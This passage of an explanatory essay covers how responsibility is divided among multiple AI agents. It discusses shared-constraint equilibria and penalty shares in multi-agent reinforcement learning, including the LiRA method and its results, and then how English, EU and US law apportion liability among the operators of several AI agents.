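It's hard to tell from data whether a driver slowed down to make room or wanted to go slower, so Remy and colleagues had to write the preferred actions by hand in the lane-swapping study. A more basic problem is that these methods learn who does give way, which isn't always who should. A car trained on the lane-swapping data would learn to defer to whoever is driving faster. Cosner and colleagues use their shares to analyse two crashes. In one, a car turns onto a road and a car already on that road keeps accelerating into it. They call the accelerating car "ultimately culpable" because it exceeded its allowance by more just before the crash, but they acknowledge that this reading is subjective. A court might well blame the driver who turned.

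### One limit, many equilibria

Among agents with their own goals, a division is stable only if it is a generalised Nash equilibrium, meaning that it satisfies the shared constraint and no agent can do better by changing its own action without breaking that constraint. There are usually many such equilibria. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) gives the example of players who divide a pie and always want more of it, where every division that uses up the whole pie is an equilibrium. If A, B and C always gain from sending another request, all 66 ways of dividing 10 requests among them are equilibria, including 10 for A and none for the others.

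Even agents with a common goal can get stuck at a poor division. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) presents an algorithm for such teams that enforces safety at every step instead of on average, and provably reaches a generalised Nash equilibrium when the numbers of states and actions are finite. But an equilibrium can still be a poor division. Suppose A sends 6 requests and B and C send 2 each, which reaches the shared limit, and B's requests are worth more to the team than A's. B can't add a request until A drops one, and A makes the result worse if it drops one while B and C change nothing.

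Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, provided a way to select one equilibrium. At an equilibrium, each agent behaves as if it paid a price for every unit of the shared limit that it uses. This price is the agent's multiplier, and different agents can have different ones. In Rosen's normalised equilibrium, the ratios between the multipliers are fixed in advance. As Altman and colleagues state it, agent i's multiplier is

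λ / rᵢ,

where λ is common to everyone and the positive weights rᵢ are chosen beforehand. Under a strict form of concavity, each choice of weights leads to exactly one equilibrium.

*Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) illustrates this with two players who share 1 unit of a resource. The first wants all of it and the second wants ½. With equal multipliers, the first gets ¾ and the second gets ¼. The division approaches 1 and 0 as the first player's multiplier falls relative to the second's, and ½ each as it rises.

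Most software for such games assumes equal multipliers, often implicitly. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) compares equal multipliers to a uniform price and unequal ones to prices that discriminate between buyers. Equal multipliers can give strange results, even though a uniform price sounds neutral. In Pustilnik and Borrelli's racing example, one car's goal is to hold up a rival behind it in the same lane, which it could do by standing still. With equal multipliers, it drives forward instead, which takes effort and lets the rival advance.

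### When equal penalty shares are best

In training, the ratios between the multipliers are set by the penalty shares. With N agents, a common multiplier λ and a share ρᵢ for agent i, the agent pays

μᵢ = N λ ρᵢ

per unit of the shared cost. If the shares are equal, every agent pays λ.

Suppose C is idle and A and B each want to send 8 requests to the service that fails above 10, so together they must cut 6. A loses x²/2 by cutting x requests, and B loses 3y²/2 by cutting y. Each further cut therefore adds a larger loss, and B loses three times as much as A for the same number of cuts. Each agent cuts until the loss from cutting a little more equals the penalty it would save. That marginal loss is x for A and 3y for B, so if the penalties per request are μ_A and μ_B, A cuts μ_A requests and B cuts μ_B/3. The multiplier λ rises until the cuts add up to 6.

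With equal shares, A cuts λ and B cuts λ/3, for a total of 6 when λ is 4.5. The table gives this result and three alternatives.

| Penalty shares (A, B) | λ | Cuts (A, B) | Losses (A, B) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 4.5 | 4.5, 1.5 | 10.1, 3.4 | 13.5 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | 6.0 | 3, 3 | 4.5, 13.5 | 18.0 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | 3.6 | 5.4, 0.6 | 14.6, 0.5 | 15.1 |
| 0.37, 0.63 | 5.2 | 3.8, 2.2 | 7.2, 7.2 | 14.5 |

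The service stays up in every case, but total loss is lowest when A and B have equal shares of responsibility. With equal shares, A still cuts three times as much as B because A loses less by cutting, and nobody had to program that difference into the system. Giving A a larger share makes it cut too much.

More generally, the total loss is lowest when every agent has the same marginal loss, since otherwise shifting some of the cut to an agent with a lower marginal loss would reduce the total. Each agent's marginal loss ends up equal to NλρᵢI, where I is 1 because each request counts once towards the limit, so the marginal losses are equal only if the shares ρᵢ are. This argument assumes that each agent's marginal loss rises as it cuts more, that every agent cuts something, and that each agent's loss depends only on its own cut. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower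 Games* and *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) connect equal multipliers to potential games, a wider class in which a single function tracks what each agent gains by changing its own action. Optimising that function under the shared constraint gives the equilibrium with equal multipliers. When payoffs are separate, the function is their sum.

Cao and colleagues object that equal penalties ignore differences in how much reward agents sacrifice. The objection fails in this example because A and B account for those differences themselves. An exact game in Cao and colleagues' own appendix also shows that equal shares are best when all agents' rewards count equally.

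Unequal shares help if some agents' losses matter more than others'. In the same game, the best shares are inversely proportional to the weights. If A and B each lose half the square of their cut but A's loss counts double, A's best share is 1/3 and B's is 2/3. A then cuts 2 and B cuts 4, so the total weighted loss is 12 instead of the 13.5 under equal shares.

Unequal shares of the penalty can also help when agents affect one another's rewards. In the appendix's other game, two agents would each like one unit of each of two resources, but only one unit of each is available. Agent 1 benefits when agent 2 uses the first resource, while agent 2 suffers when agent 1 uses it. These effects are reversed for the second resource. The best solution gives agent 1 three quarters of the penalty for the first resource and a quarter of the penalty for the second, which yields a total reward of −3/8, compared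 with −1/2 for equal shares. If each agent must have the same share for both resources, equal shares are again the best available.

In a third case, the choice can't be divided. In the corridor example, where one of two delivery robots carries an urgent package, each robot must either wait or go. Cao and colleagues imagine that both robots would wait if their penalties were equal, and that the one without the package would wait if it had the larger share of the penalty.

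### Learning the shares during training

Unequal shares may also help agents that are still learning, because the argument for equal shares assumes that every agent already responds in the best way to its penalty. Cao and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation or LiRA, learns the shares while the agents train. Agent i's training reward at each step is

rᵢ − Σₖ N λₖ ρᵢₖ cₖ,

where cₖ is the shared cost for constraint k and the shares for each constraint add up to 1. After some updates, each multiplier changes to

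λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + β(Ĉₖ − dₖ)).

Here Ĉₖ is the measured cost, dₖ the budget and β the step size. As in SafeDiSTL, the multiplier depends only on the total cost. But SafeDiSTL splits each violation among the agents according to their influence, while LiRA sets shares by what improves the total reward.

The paper's first theorem covers games with smooth, concave rewards and convex costs, under conditions that make the equilibrium unique for any given shares. As the shares ρ vary, the equilibrium θ*(ρ) moves smoothly, and every constraint that is binding stays exactly at its budget:

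Cₖ(θ*(ρ)) = dₖ.

Total reward W can vary with the shares, as in the table above. If the slope of W at the current shares isn't zero, some small change in the shares will increase W. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the slope is ever nonzero, and in the example of A and B it is zero at equal shares.

To choose shares before the agents have settled, LiRA tries them out. It copies the current state of training M times and lets each copy train for q updates. It then measures the total original reward, without penalties. The second theorem shows how to estimate the effect of the shares on this result:

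∇V = E[ dW(θ_q)/dφ ] + E[ W(θ_q) Σ sₜ ].

V is the expected total reward after q updates, θ_q is the agents' policies at that point, and φ is the adjustable numbers that determine the shares. The first term measures how the shares change what the agents learn from the data they collected. The second accounts for agents with different policies collecting different data later, and sₜ measures how the shares change the probability of each batch. This second effect appears only from the second update onwards, so q must be at least 2 to capture it.

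LiRA then discards the copies, adjusts the shares and trains the real agents for a while before repeating the process. In the building task described below, it used 8 copies with 2 updates each for every 10 real updates. Compared with using equal shares, this adds 16 batches of data, plus 8 trial runs to measure the results.

### Four tasks

Cao and colleagues compared LiRA with equal shares and with a method that learns a separate multiplier for each agent. The tasks were cooling three buildings under a cap on their combined electricity use, restocking 400 products, harvesting a common resource with seven agents, and driving four cars. The table shows averages and standard deviations over six seeds for driving and three for the other tasks. Higher reward is better, including where it is negative.

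| Task and outcome | Budget | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings: reward (thousands) | – | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| Buildings: use above the cap (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| Inventory: reward (millions) | – | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| Inventory: rejected orders, link 1 (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
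| Inventory: rejected orders, link 2 (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| Harvest: reward | – | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| Harvest: shared cost | 68.00 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| Driving: reward | – | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| Driving: safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

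LiRA has the highest average reward in every task. Its largest gain over equal shares is 29%, in driving, but most of the gains are small compared with the variation between seeds. All the methods used the same seeds, so the differences may be more consistent within matched runs than they appear in the table.

The methods stayed within budget less reliably than the averages suggest. In the inventory task, every method exceeded the budget for the first of the two links between warehouses and stores. LiRA came closest, at almost 5% over. In the building and driving tasks, LiRA's average is within budget, but its results vary so much across runs that at least one run in each task must have gone over. In the driving task, going over means more than one safety event per thousand steps.

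The harvest result is hard to attribute to the shares. The agents used only about half of their budget, and when a limit has room to spare, its multiplier eventually falls to zero, which makes every agent's penalty zero whatever its share. The shares could have mattered only earlier in training, and with three seeds the gain could also be partly luck.

### What happened in the three buildings

The building task best shows the effect of unequal shares. Each of the three buildings earns a reward for comfort, and the shared cost measures how much their combined electricity use exceeds a cap at each step. The separate multipliers started equal and received the same signal about the total, so they stayed equal and gave exactly the same result as equal shares.

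Cao and colleagues examined one seed in detail. With equal shares, building 1 was too cold for 314 of the 719 steps, building 2 was too cold for 232, and building 3 was too warm for 318. LiRA gave the two cold buildings larger shares.

| Building | Learned share | Change in electricity (kWh) | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.395 | −37.6 | +4,430 |
| 2 | 0.387 | −32.7 | +480 |
| 3 | 0.218 | −18.9 | −30 |

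Energy use above the cap fell from 25.42 to 23.78 kWh. Total reward rose by 4,880, about twice the average gain over the three seeds, so the other two seeds gained about 1,100 on average.

No agent really gave way here, because the first two buildings were wasting electricity by cooling to uncomfortable temperatures and would have done better by cooling less even without a penalty. Agents that had finished learning wouldn't behave like that, but these had trained for only 3,600 steps, about five times the length of the test. The result is good evidence that well-chosen shares can speed up learning, but not that they identify the agent that would lose least by giving way.

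The gain also depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues tried six variations on the same three seeds, changing one setting at a time. All six exceeded the electricity budget on average, and three had a lower reward than equal shares. Halving the update size lowered the average reward to −20.67 thousand. Some of the reported setting's advantage may come from its being the best of seven on these seeds.

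Cao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't satisfy the conditions of the first theorem, and that the second doesn't guarantee any improvement for them. LiRA's shares are also the same in every situation. In the corridor, a different robot may have the urgent package on the next trip, but fixed shares would still put more pressure on the same robot to wait. Cosner and colleagues' shares depend on the situation, but they aren't chosen to maximise any agent's reward.

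### When only the agents know their costs

LiRA also needs to see every agent's reward. Companies that compete may not want to reveal what a delay costs them, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026), in *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*, use an auction instead. When the agents' preferred actions would be unsafe, they bid for "avoidance credits", which add up to 1 and work like a right of way. An agent with credit cᵢ has to supply the correction

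Δᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) S / Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ),

where S is the total correction needed. These amounts always add up to S, so the bidding can't compromise safety.

Each agent pays for its credit based on how much the others lose by its presence, as measured by their bids. Suppose two robots meet, and one bids 3 for the whole credit while the other bids 1. The higher bidder keeps its course and pays 1, and the other makes the entire correction. A robot that overstates its urgency risks paying more for the right of way than it is worth to that robot.

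The formula works less well for larger groups. With three agents, the amounts 1 − cⱼ add up to 2, so even an agent with no credit makes only half of the correction. The other two have to do the rest, even if that agent could have made the whole correction without giving anything up. The agents also commit to their shares by bidding when the danger first appears, before they know how much correction will be needed.

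## How does the law divide one harm among several wrongdoers?

Auctions and penalty shares settle in advance who gives way. If nobody does and harm results, a court may have to decide who pays. Suppose the company that runs the online service sues the operators of A, B and C for the 120 it lost in the outage. It can't sue the agents, because an AI system is not a legal person in English or American law. The court finds all three operators negligent, A's for ignoring a bug that made its agent repeat requests and the other two for ignoring their allotments. It puts half the fault on A's operator and a quarter on each of the others, so their shares are 60, 30 and 30.

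### The whole sum from one, or a share from each

Under joint and several liability, the company can collect the full 120 from any one operator, or some from each, but no more than 120 in total. Under several liability, B's operator owes only 30, and the company has to win against all three operators to recover the full 120.

The choice between these rules matters only when a court can't divide the harm. If A had corrupted one set of records and B another, each operator would be liable for the records its own agent damaged. An outage can't be divided that way. *Causation in Clinical Negligence* (Charles and Turton, 2022) explains that in English law, two wrongdoers who together cause an injury that can't be divided between them are each liable for all of it.

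An operator that pays more than its share can claim contribution from the others. If B's operator pays the 120, it can claim 60 from A's operator and 30 from C's. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a court award whatever is just and equitable given each party's responsibility for the damage. Judges consider how blameworthy each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the damage, but the Act has no formula for combining the two. A split by use or by Shapley value would give different shares from the 60, 30 and 30 assumed here.

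A company can compensate for harm before anyone sues it and still seek contribution from others responsible. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Supreme Court addresses recoverability of voluntarily incurred loss in negligence* describes *URS v BDW*, in which the UK Supreme Court rejected a general rule that voluntarily incurred losses are unrecoverable. The court also allowed a property developer that had repaired unsafe buildings to seek contribution from its engineers, although no owner had sued the developer. B's operator could probably compensate the service immediately and dispute how to divide the cost later.

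Contracts can change the final shares too. The vendor of B's agent may have promised to cover losses like this one, or excluded liability for them. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes application developers as the "squeezed middle", because they may be unable to pass a loss on to the company that built the underlying model. But such contracts don't normally bind a victim who never signed them.

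### When one operator cannot pay

If all three operators can pay and every contribution claim succeeds, they end up paying 60, 30 and 30 under both rules. The results differ when an operator is bankrupt or out of reach. The table shows what the victim recovers and what the solvent operators finally pay. Its last row follows a California rule that applies joint and several liability to economic losses but only several liability to losses such as pain. Because the outage example involves no pain, that row assumes instead that the 120 compensates an injured person, with 40 of it for pain.

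| Rule | A's operator can't pay | A's and C's operators can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Victim gets 120; B pays 60, C pays 60 | Victim gets 120; B pays 120 |
| Several | Victim gets 60; B pays 30, C pays 30 | Victim gets 30; B pays 30 |
| Joint and several only for a party with most of the fault | Victim gets 60; B pays 30, C pays 30 | Victim gets 30; B pays 30 |
| Joint and several only for economic loss | Victim gets 100; B pays 50, C pays 50 | Victim gets 90; B pays 90 |

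The first row assumes that B's and C's operators split the missing 60 in proportion to their own fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that a proportional split is much more common in American law than an equal one. In a 1983 California case, two solvent defendants had 10% and 40% of the fault, and the court raised their shares to 20% and 80%.

Some courts and statutes make a careless victim bear part of the shortfall too. Suppose the service's engineers had failed to install a limiter, and the court puts 20% of the fault on the service, 40% on A's operator and 20% on each of the others. A's operator owes 48 but is bankrupt. The other three parties are equally at fault, so they divide the 48 equally, at 16 each. The service then bears 40 of its loss and recovers 80. It would recover 96 under ordinary joint and several liability and 48 under several liability.

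The rule in the third row is a popular compromise in American states, which usually set the threshold at 50% or 51% of the fault. It works badly for joint violations because when many operators each contribute a little, probably none of them has most of the fault. The victim is then left with several liability, under which each operator owes only its own share. The outcome also depends on who is responsible for the AI system's own conduct. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold. A company held responsible for its agent as if the agent were an employee could cross a threshold in the same way.

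### When nobody can tell which act did it

This section has so far assumed that the court knows what each agent did. Suppose instead that the log in the factory shows both planners sent the robot arm a dangerous order, but not which order moved it. Each operator can argue that the victim hasn't proved its planner caused the harm.

The Supreme Court of California faced this problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters fired carelessly toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his, and since neither could, both were liable for the whole injury. This rule is called alternative liability. In the factory, either operator might have to pay the worker's full 120, although only one planner's order moved the arm.

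The argument is weaker when there are many possible culprits, because one of two hunters is as likely as not to have fired the pellet, but one of 200 almost certainly didn't. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother took during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it to the same formula, and she couldn't tell which one had supplied her mother. The court that had decided the hunters' case allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each was liable for a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the DES her mother took. A company with 15% of the market would owe 18 of an award of 120. It would pay this to every such victim, including the 85% or so whom it hadn't harmed, so over many cases it would pay for about as much harm as it had caused.

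In 1988 the court added that this liability is several only. If the companies in court sold 70% of the drug, the victim recovers 84 of the 120.

Dividing liability by market share makes sense only if every unit sold was equally dangerous. Most American courts have refused to do this for asbestos, because asbestos products vary in how much dust they release. Agents vary even more, since operators give them different tools and instructions. Market shares would fit best where many operators ran the same model with the same flaw and left no records. Even then, someone would have to decide whether to measure the shares by users, agents or requests.

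English judges dealt with a related problem in *Fairchild* (2002). Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and science couldn't show which exposure had caused a worker's mesothelioma, a type of cancer. The House of Lords held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make an employer liable. In a later case, it held that each employer had to pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Within months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma and made the employers jointly and severally liable. According to A&O Shearman, courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, though some lawyers argue that they should.

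### Two waste plants on one river

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of judges, lawyers and academics with government backing, published a legal statement on harms caused by AI on 7 July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it. The statement covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. It does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to find it persuasive. The UKJT concludes that existing law can generally cope, with contracts settling most disputes between companies that have them and negligence law settling most of the rest.

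Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, describe an example that the drafters added after a public consultation. Two waste plants negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold. Human employees run one plant, and an AI system runs the other. The UKJT uses the example to explain material contribution, which allows a court to hold a wrongdoer liable for adding to the harm even if the harm would have happened without that wrongdoer's contribution.

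Whether this principle is needed depends on how much each plant discharged. Suppose the threshold is 10 tonnes. If each plant discharged 6 tonnes, the river would have stayed below the threshold had either one discharged nothing, so both are but-for causes and the ordinary test is enough. If each discharged 11 tonnes, either discharge alone would have crossed the threshold, so each plant could have the defence that the harm would have happened without it. The material contribution principle rules out that defence. Both plants are liable in either case, even if an AI system ran one of them, provided that its operator was negligent.

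The published summaries differ on when the principle applies. Mishcon de Reya limit it to cases where no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for the harm. Two equal discharges cannot meet that condition, because if neither is enough alone, both are necessary. B in the request example meets it, since its 5 requests were neither necessary for the outage nor enough to cause it. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes a harm that would have happened anyway, which covers both B and the plants that discharge 11 tonnes each. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, adds that the wrongdoers' actions together must have been a but-for cause. They were in all these cases. For example, there would have been no outage without the requests.

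Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve both report that the UK Supreme Court has recently endorsed material contribution as a general principle, but neither firm names the judgment. The court reasoned similarly in *Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd v The Financial Conduct Authority and others* (2021), which concerned insurance for business losses during the Covid-19 pandemic. The judges imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it still seemed right to call each of them a cause. Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court's application of causation principles has wide implications* (2021) points out that this reasoning relaxed the but-for test for insurance. The case therefore doesn't settle what a negligent operator owes.

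English courts limit the use of material contribution. Under a Court of Appeal decision summarised by LexisNexis, a judge should try the but-for test first and turn to material contribution only if that test can't resolve the case for either side. Increasing the risk of harm also doesn't count as contributing to the harm itself. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* describes claims over Covid-19 infections in care homes, which failed because the claimants couldn't link any infection to virus particles the defendants were responsible for. The judge feared that accepting a mere increase in risk would extend *Fairchild* to ordinary disease claims without its safeguards.

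An agent that sends requests to an overloaded service has clearly added to the overload. An agent's contribution is harder to establish if it sent a misleading message to another agent, which may have ignored it. The claimant would have to show that the message affected what the second agent did. For this kind of problem, the UKJT suggests experiments such as rerunning a system with different inputs or guardrails.

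Missing records may count against whoever should have kept them. Mandagere explains that if a defendant's breach of duty made something hard to prove, an English court will view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The UKJT thinks this could apply to a developer that should have recorded an AI system's inputs but didn't. By contrast, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a condition called Blackstone consistency, under which a gap in the logs can only lower an agent's blame. The English approach gives operators less incentive to keep poor logs.

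Material contribution deals with causation, but the claimant still has to prove that somebody was negligent. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the UKJT considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system caused autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This exception could matter a lot when several agents cause harm together. Each operator may have tested its own agent and found it safe, and may say it couldn't have foreseen how the agents would act together. If the court accepts this from all of them, nobody is liable and "the risk of harm lies where it falls", as the UKJT's statement puts it (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The UKJT notes that systems of several agents can behave in unintended ways, and that courts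 may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous AI liable unless tort law develops further. But as such failures become better known, operators should find it harder to call them unforeseeable.

### Laws that cover software and AI

The European Union has gone further for harm to individuals. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) contrasts this with English law, under which an AI-enabled fridge probably counts as a product but standalone software probably doesn't. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing that point.

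Article 12 of the directive makes two or more economic operators jointly and severally liable if they are liable for the same damage, and leaves contribution between them to national law. "Economic operator" covers manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, which differs from the sense of "operator" used so far. A business that merely uses an agent is not usually an economic operator. If a worker in the factory is hurt because both planning agents were defective, the worker can claim full compensation from the maker of either planner.

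Under the directive, whether a product is defective also depends on the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. An agent that is safe alone could therefore be defective because of how it behaves alongside others. This would help with the combinations that Spera describes.

But the directive wouldn't help the company that runs the online service. It compensates natural persons for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. The lost 120 is a business loss, so the company would have to rely on contract or negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the previous rules, so the first judgments on Article 12 are probably years away.

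California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. A's operator therefore couldn't argue that its agent decided by itself to send 6 requests. It could still argue that it didn't cause the outage, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the other two operators share the fault. AB 316 keeps a human or a company in the case, but it doesn't determine how much each one pays.

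From January 2027, Colorado law will require courts to divide responsibility between the developers and deployers of an automated system according to their relative fault. The rule covers only discrimination claims under state law in which the system materially influenced an important decision.

There are hardly any judgments applying these laws. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, wrote after the UKJT's statement appeared that very few AI liability cases had reached the courts. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* mentions a German case about a single website chatbot deployed by one company, in which an appeal court in Hamm treated the chatbot's false statements as the company's own. None of these commentaries on the UKJT's statement cites a judgment that divides a loss among the operators of several AI agents. Their reasoning relies on analogies with asbestos, hospitals and rivers.

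### Where mock jurors put the AI's share

In American trials, juries often decide the percentages. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when jurors want to blame an AI system and the law doesn't let them. They recruited 199 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific and gave each of them two of four invented cases. The AI in these cases helped someone fake a kidnapping, produced a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, leaked an unpublished manuscript, or deleted business data. Each case had a victim, a user who instructed the AI, and a deployer, the company that provided the system. The study doesn't separate deployers from the developers of the underlying models, on the grounds that those companies can settle their shares by contract.

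Participants divided the fault three times. The first time, they could assign some of it to the AI system. Then they learned that the system wasn't a legal person, and divided the fault again among the other three parties. Before the third round, they learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money, and during it a calculator showed them the consequences as they typed.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. They did so more often when the deployer had helped to cause the harm (almost 40% of answers about the manuscript) than when it hadn't (about 10% for the weight-loss plan). When they had to reassign the AI's share of the blame, most didn't give all of it to the deployer. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to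 the deployer and 45% to the user. If the deployer had absorbed the AI's share, its part of an award of 120 would have been 66. It was 36 instead, and the victim's own share of the loss rose from 12 to 30.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". If we assume the deployer should take over all of the AI's share, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 answers (73%). That is a demanding standard, because someone who scales up the other three shares in proportion also counts as leaking blame. Compared with proportional scaling, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Some of this may be noise. No group of participants divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times, so the experiment can't show how much people's answers change just because they are asked again.

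The third round tested whether jurors adjust their findings of fault to get the payment they want. A third of participants learned only rules under which payments rise or fall smoothly with fault. The others each learned one rule with a "cliff", a point where a small change in fault changes the payment sharply. Under joint and several liability, a deployer with no fault owes nothing, but one with 1% can owe the user's share too. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. The other two cliff rules had their cliffs at about half of the fault.

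| Rule with a cliff | Rise in findings that favour the victim (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | 0.6 | −6.4 to 7.5 |
| Contributory negligence | 2.2 | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| Victim barred at 50% of the fault | 4.7 | −3.0 to 12.5 |
| Joint and several liability from 51% of the fault | 6.8 | −1.3 to 14.9 |
| All four combined | 3.9 | 0.3 to 7.6 |

Among people who learned a rule with a sharp threshold, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. Those who crossed and gave a reason usually offered a new argument about the facts and didn't mention the money. One person raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, on the assumption that the deployer had told the user the data would be safe, a detail that was not in the case.

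Nguyen and colleagues argue from these results that American states should apply joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a harm that can't be divided. Users usually have less money than deployers, so the victim may never be compensated for blame that leaks to a user. If the user in the example with shares of 25%, 30% and 45% were bankrupt, the victim would recover 36 of the 120 under several liability and 90 under joint and several liability. The rule can't restore the remaining 30, which is the victim's own share, and in 24% of the answers that blamed the AI, blame leaked only to the victim. There is precedent for such an exception in Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability for negligence but make exceptions for toxic spills.

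The leakage results support the proposal better than the cliff results do. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make a deployer pay, but the interval for joint and several liability is still consistent with a rise of 7.5 points. Participants also had little reason to invent fault, because nobody told them whether the user could pay. Courts often keep that information from real jurors too, but those jurors may guess that a large AI company has more money than one of its customers. The participants also decided alone, without the arguments that jurors have with one another.

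### Paying for everything at 1% fault

The main objection to joint and several liability is that a party slightly at fault may pay for nearly everything. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a victim who loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault. Defendant A is also 1% at fault, and Defendant B, who has much less money, is 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from A, which is 99 times A's share. A can claim contribution from B, but if B is bankrupt the claim is worthless.

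This is harder to accept if the percentages are unreliable. One mock juror who had put all the fault on the user in the second round gave the victim and the deployer 10% each in the third, without explanation. On an award of 120, that change would raise the deployer's maximum liability from nothing to 108. A finding like this could ruin a small developer, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal might slow innovation by smaller companies. They expect stronger incentives for safety to outweigh that drawback, but their experiment didn't test whether they would.

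Several liability is also unfair, because A pays $1,000 and the victim bears the other $99,000, although both were equally at fault. Many other victims are not at fault at all, while A was at least negligent. If B's missing share were divided between A and the victim in proportion to their fault, each would bear $50,000. That seems the fairest result in this example, but a victim who was not at fault would still recover everything from A, just as under ordinary joint and several liability.

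If 100 operators are each 1% at fault, several liability means the victim has to find and sue all of them to recover in full, including any in other countries. Joint and several liability lets the victim sue one operator for the full amount, and that operator then has to pursue the other 99 for their shares. It is more likely than the victim to have logs showing which other agents were involved, but it may be a tiny company that the victim sued only because it was easy to find.

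## Can one party, or the group itself, be made to answer for everyone?

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect full damages from one wrongdoer, but in a negligence case the victim must first prove that this wrongdoer was at fault. The law could instead make one party, chosen in advance, liable for the whole loss and let that party recover what it can from the others. The victim would then need to find out much less about which agent did what.

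Any party made to answer for everyone has to be a human or an organisation, because an AI system isn't a legal person. The usual way to make one party answer for another is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Mishcon de Reya explain that the UKJT thinks this can't apply to an AI system in English law, because the system can't itself commit a wrong. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the Law Commission has raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems, so the position of AI systems could change.

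Nguyen and colleagues explain that, in American law, treating an AI system as its deployer's employee would add the system's entire share of the fault to the deployer's, even in states with several liability. If jurors put 50% of the fault for the outage on agent A and 10% on A's operator, the operator would owe 72 of the 120. But this covers only the operator's own agent. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that hiring a contractor doesn't trigger vicarious liability, and that courts decide who is a contractor by looking at the contract and at how much control the hiring party had. An agent that another company built and runs looks more like a contractor than an employee.

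### Combinations that no human approved

So far A, B and C have worked separately. Suppose instead that a customer asks A for a market report, A hands part of the work to B, and B calls C. A different company built each agent. Srinivasan argues in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that existing law handles this badly because no human chose this combination of agents.

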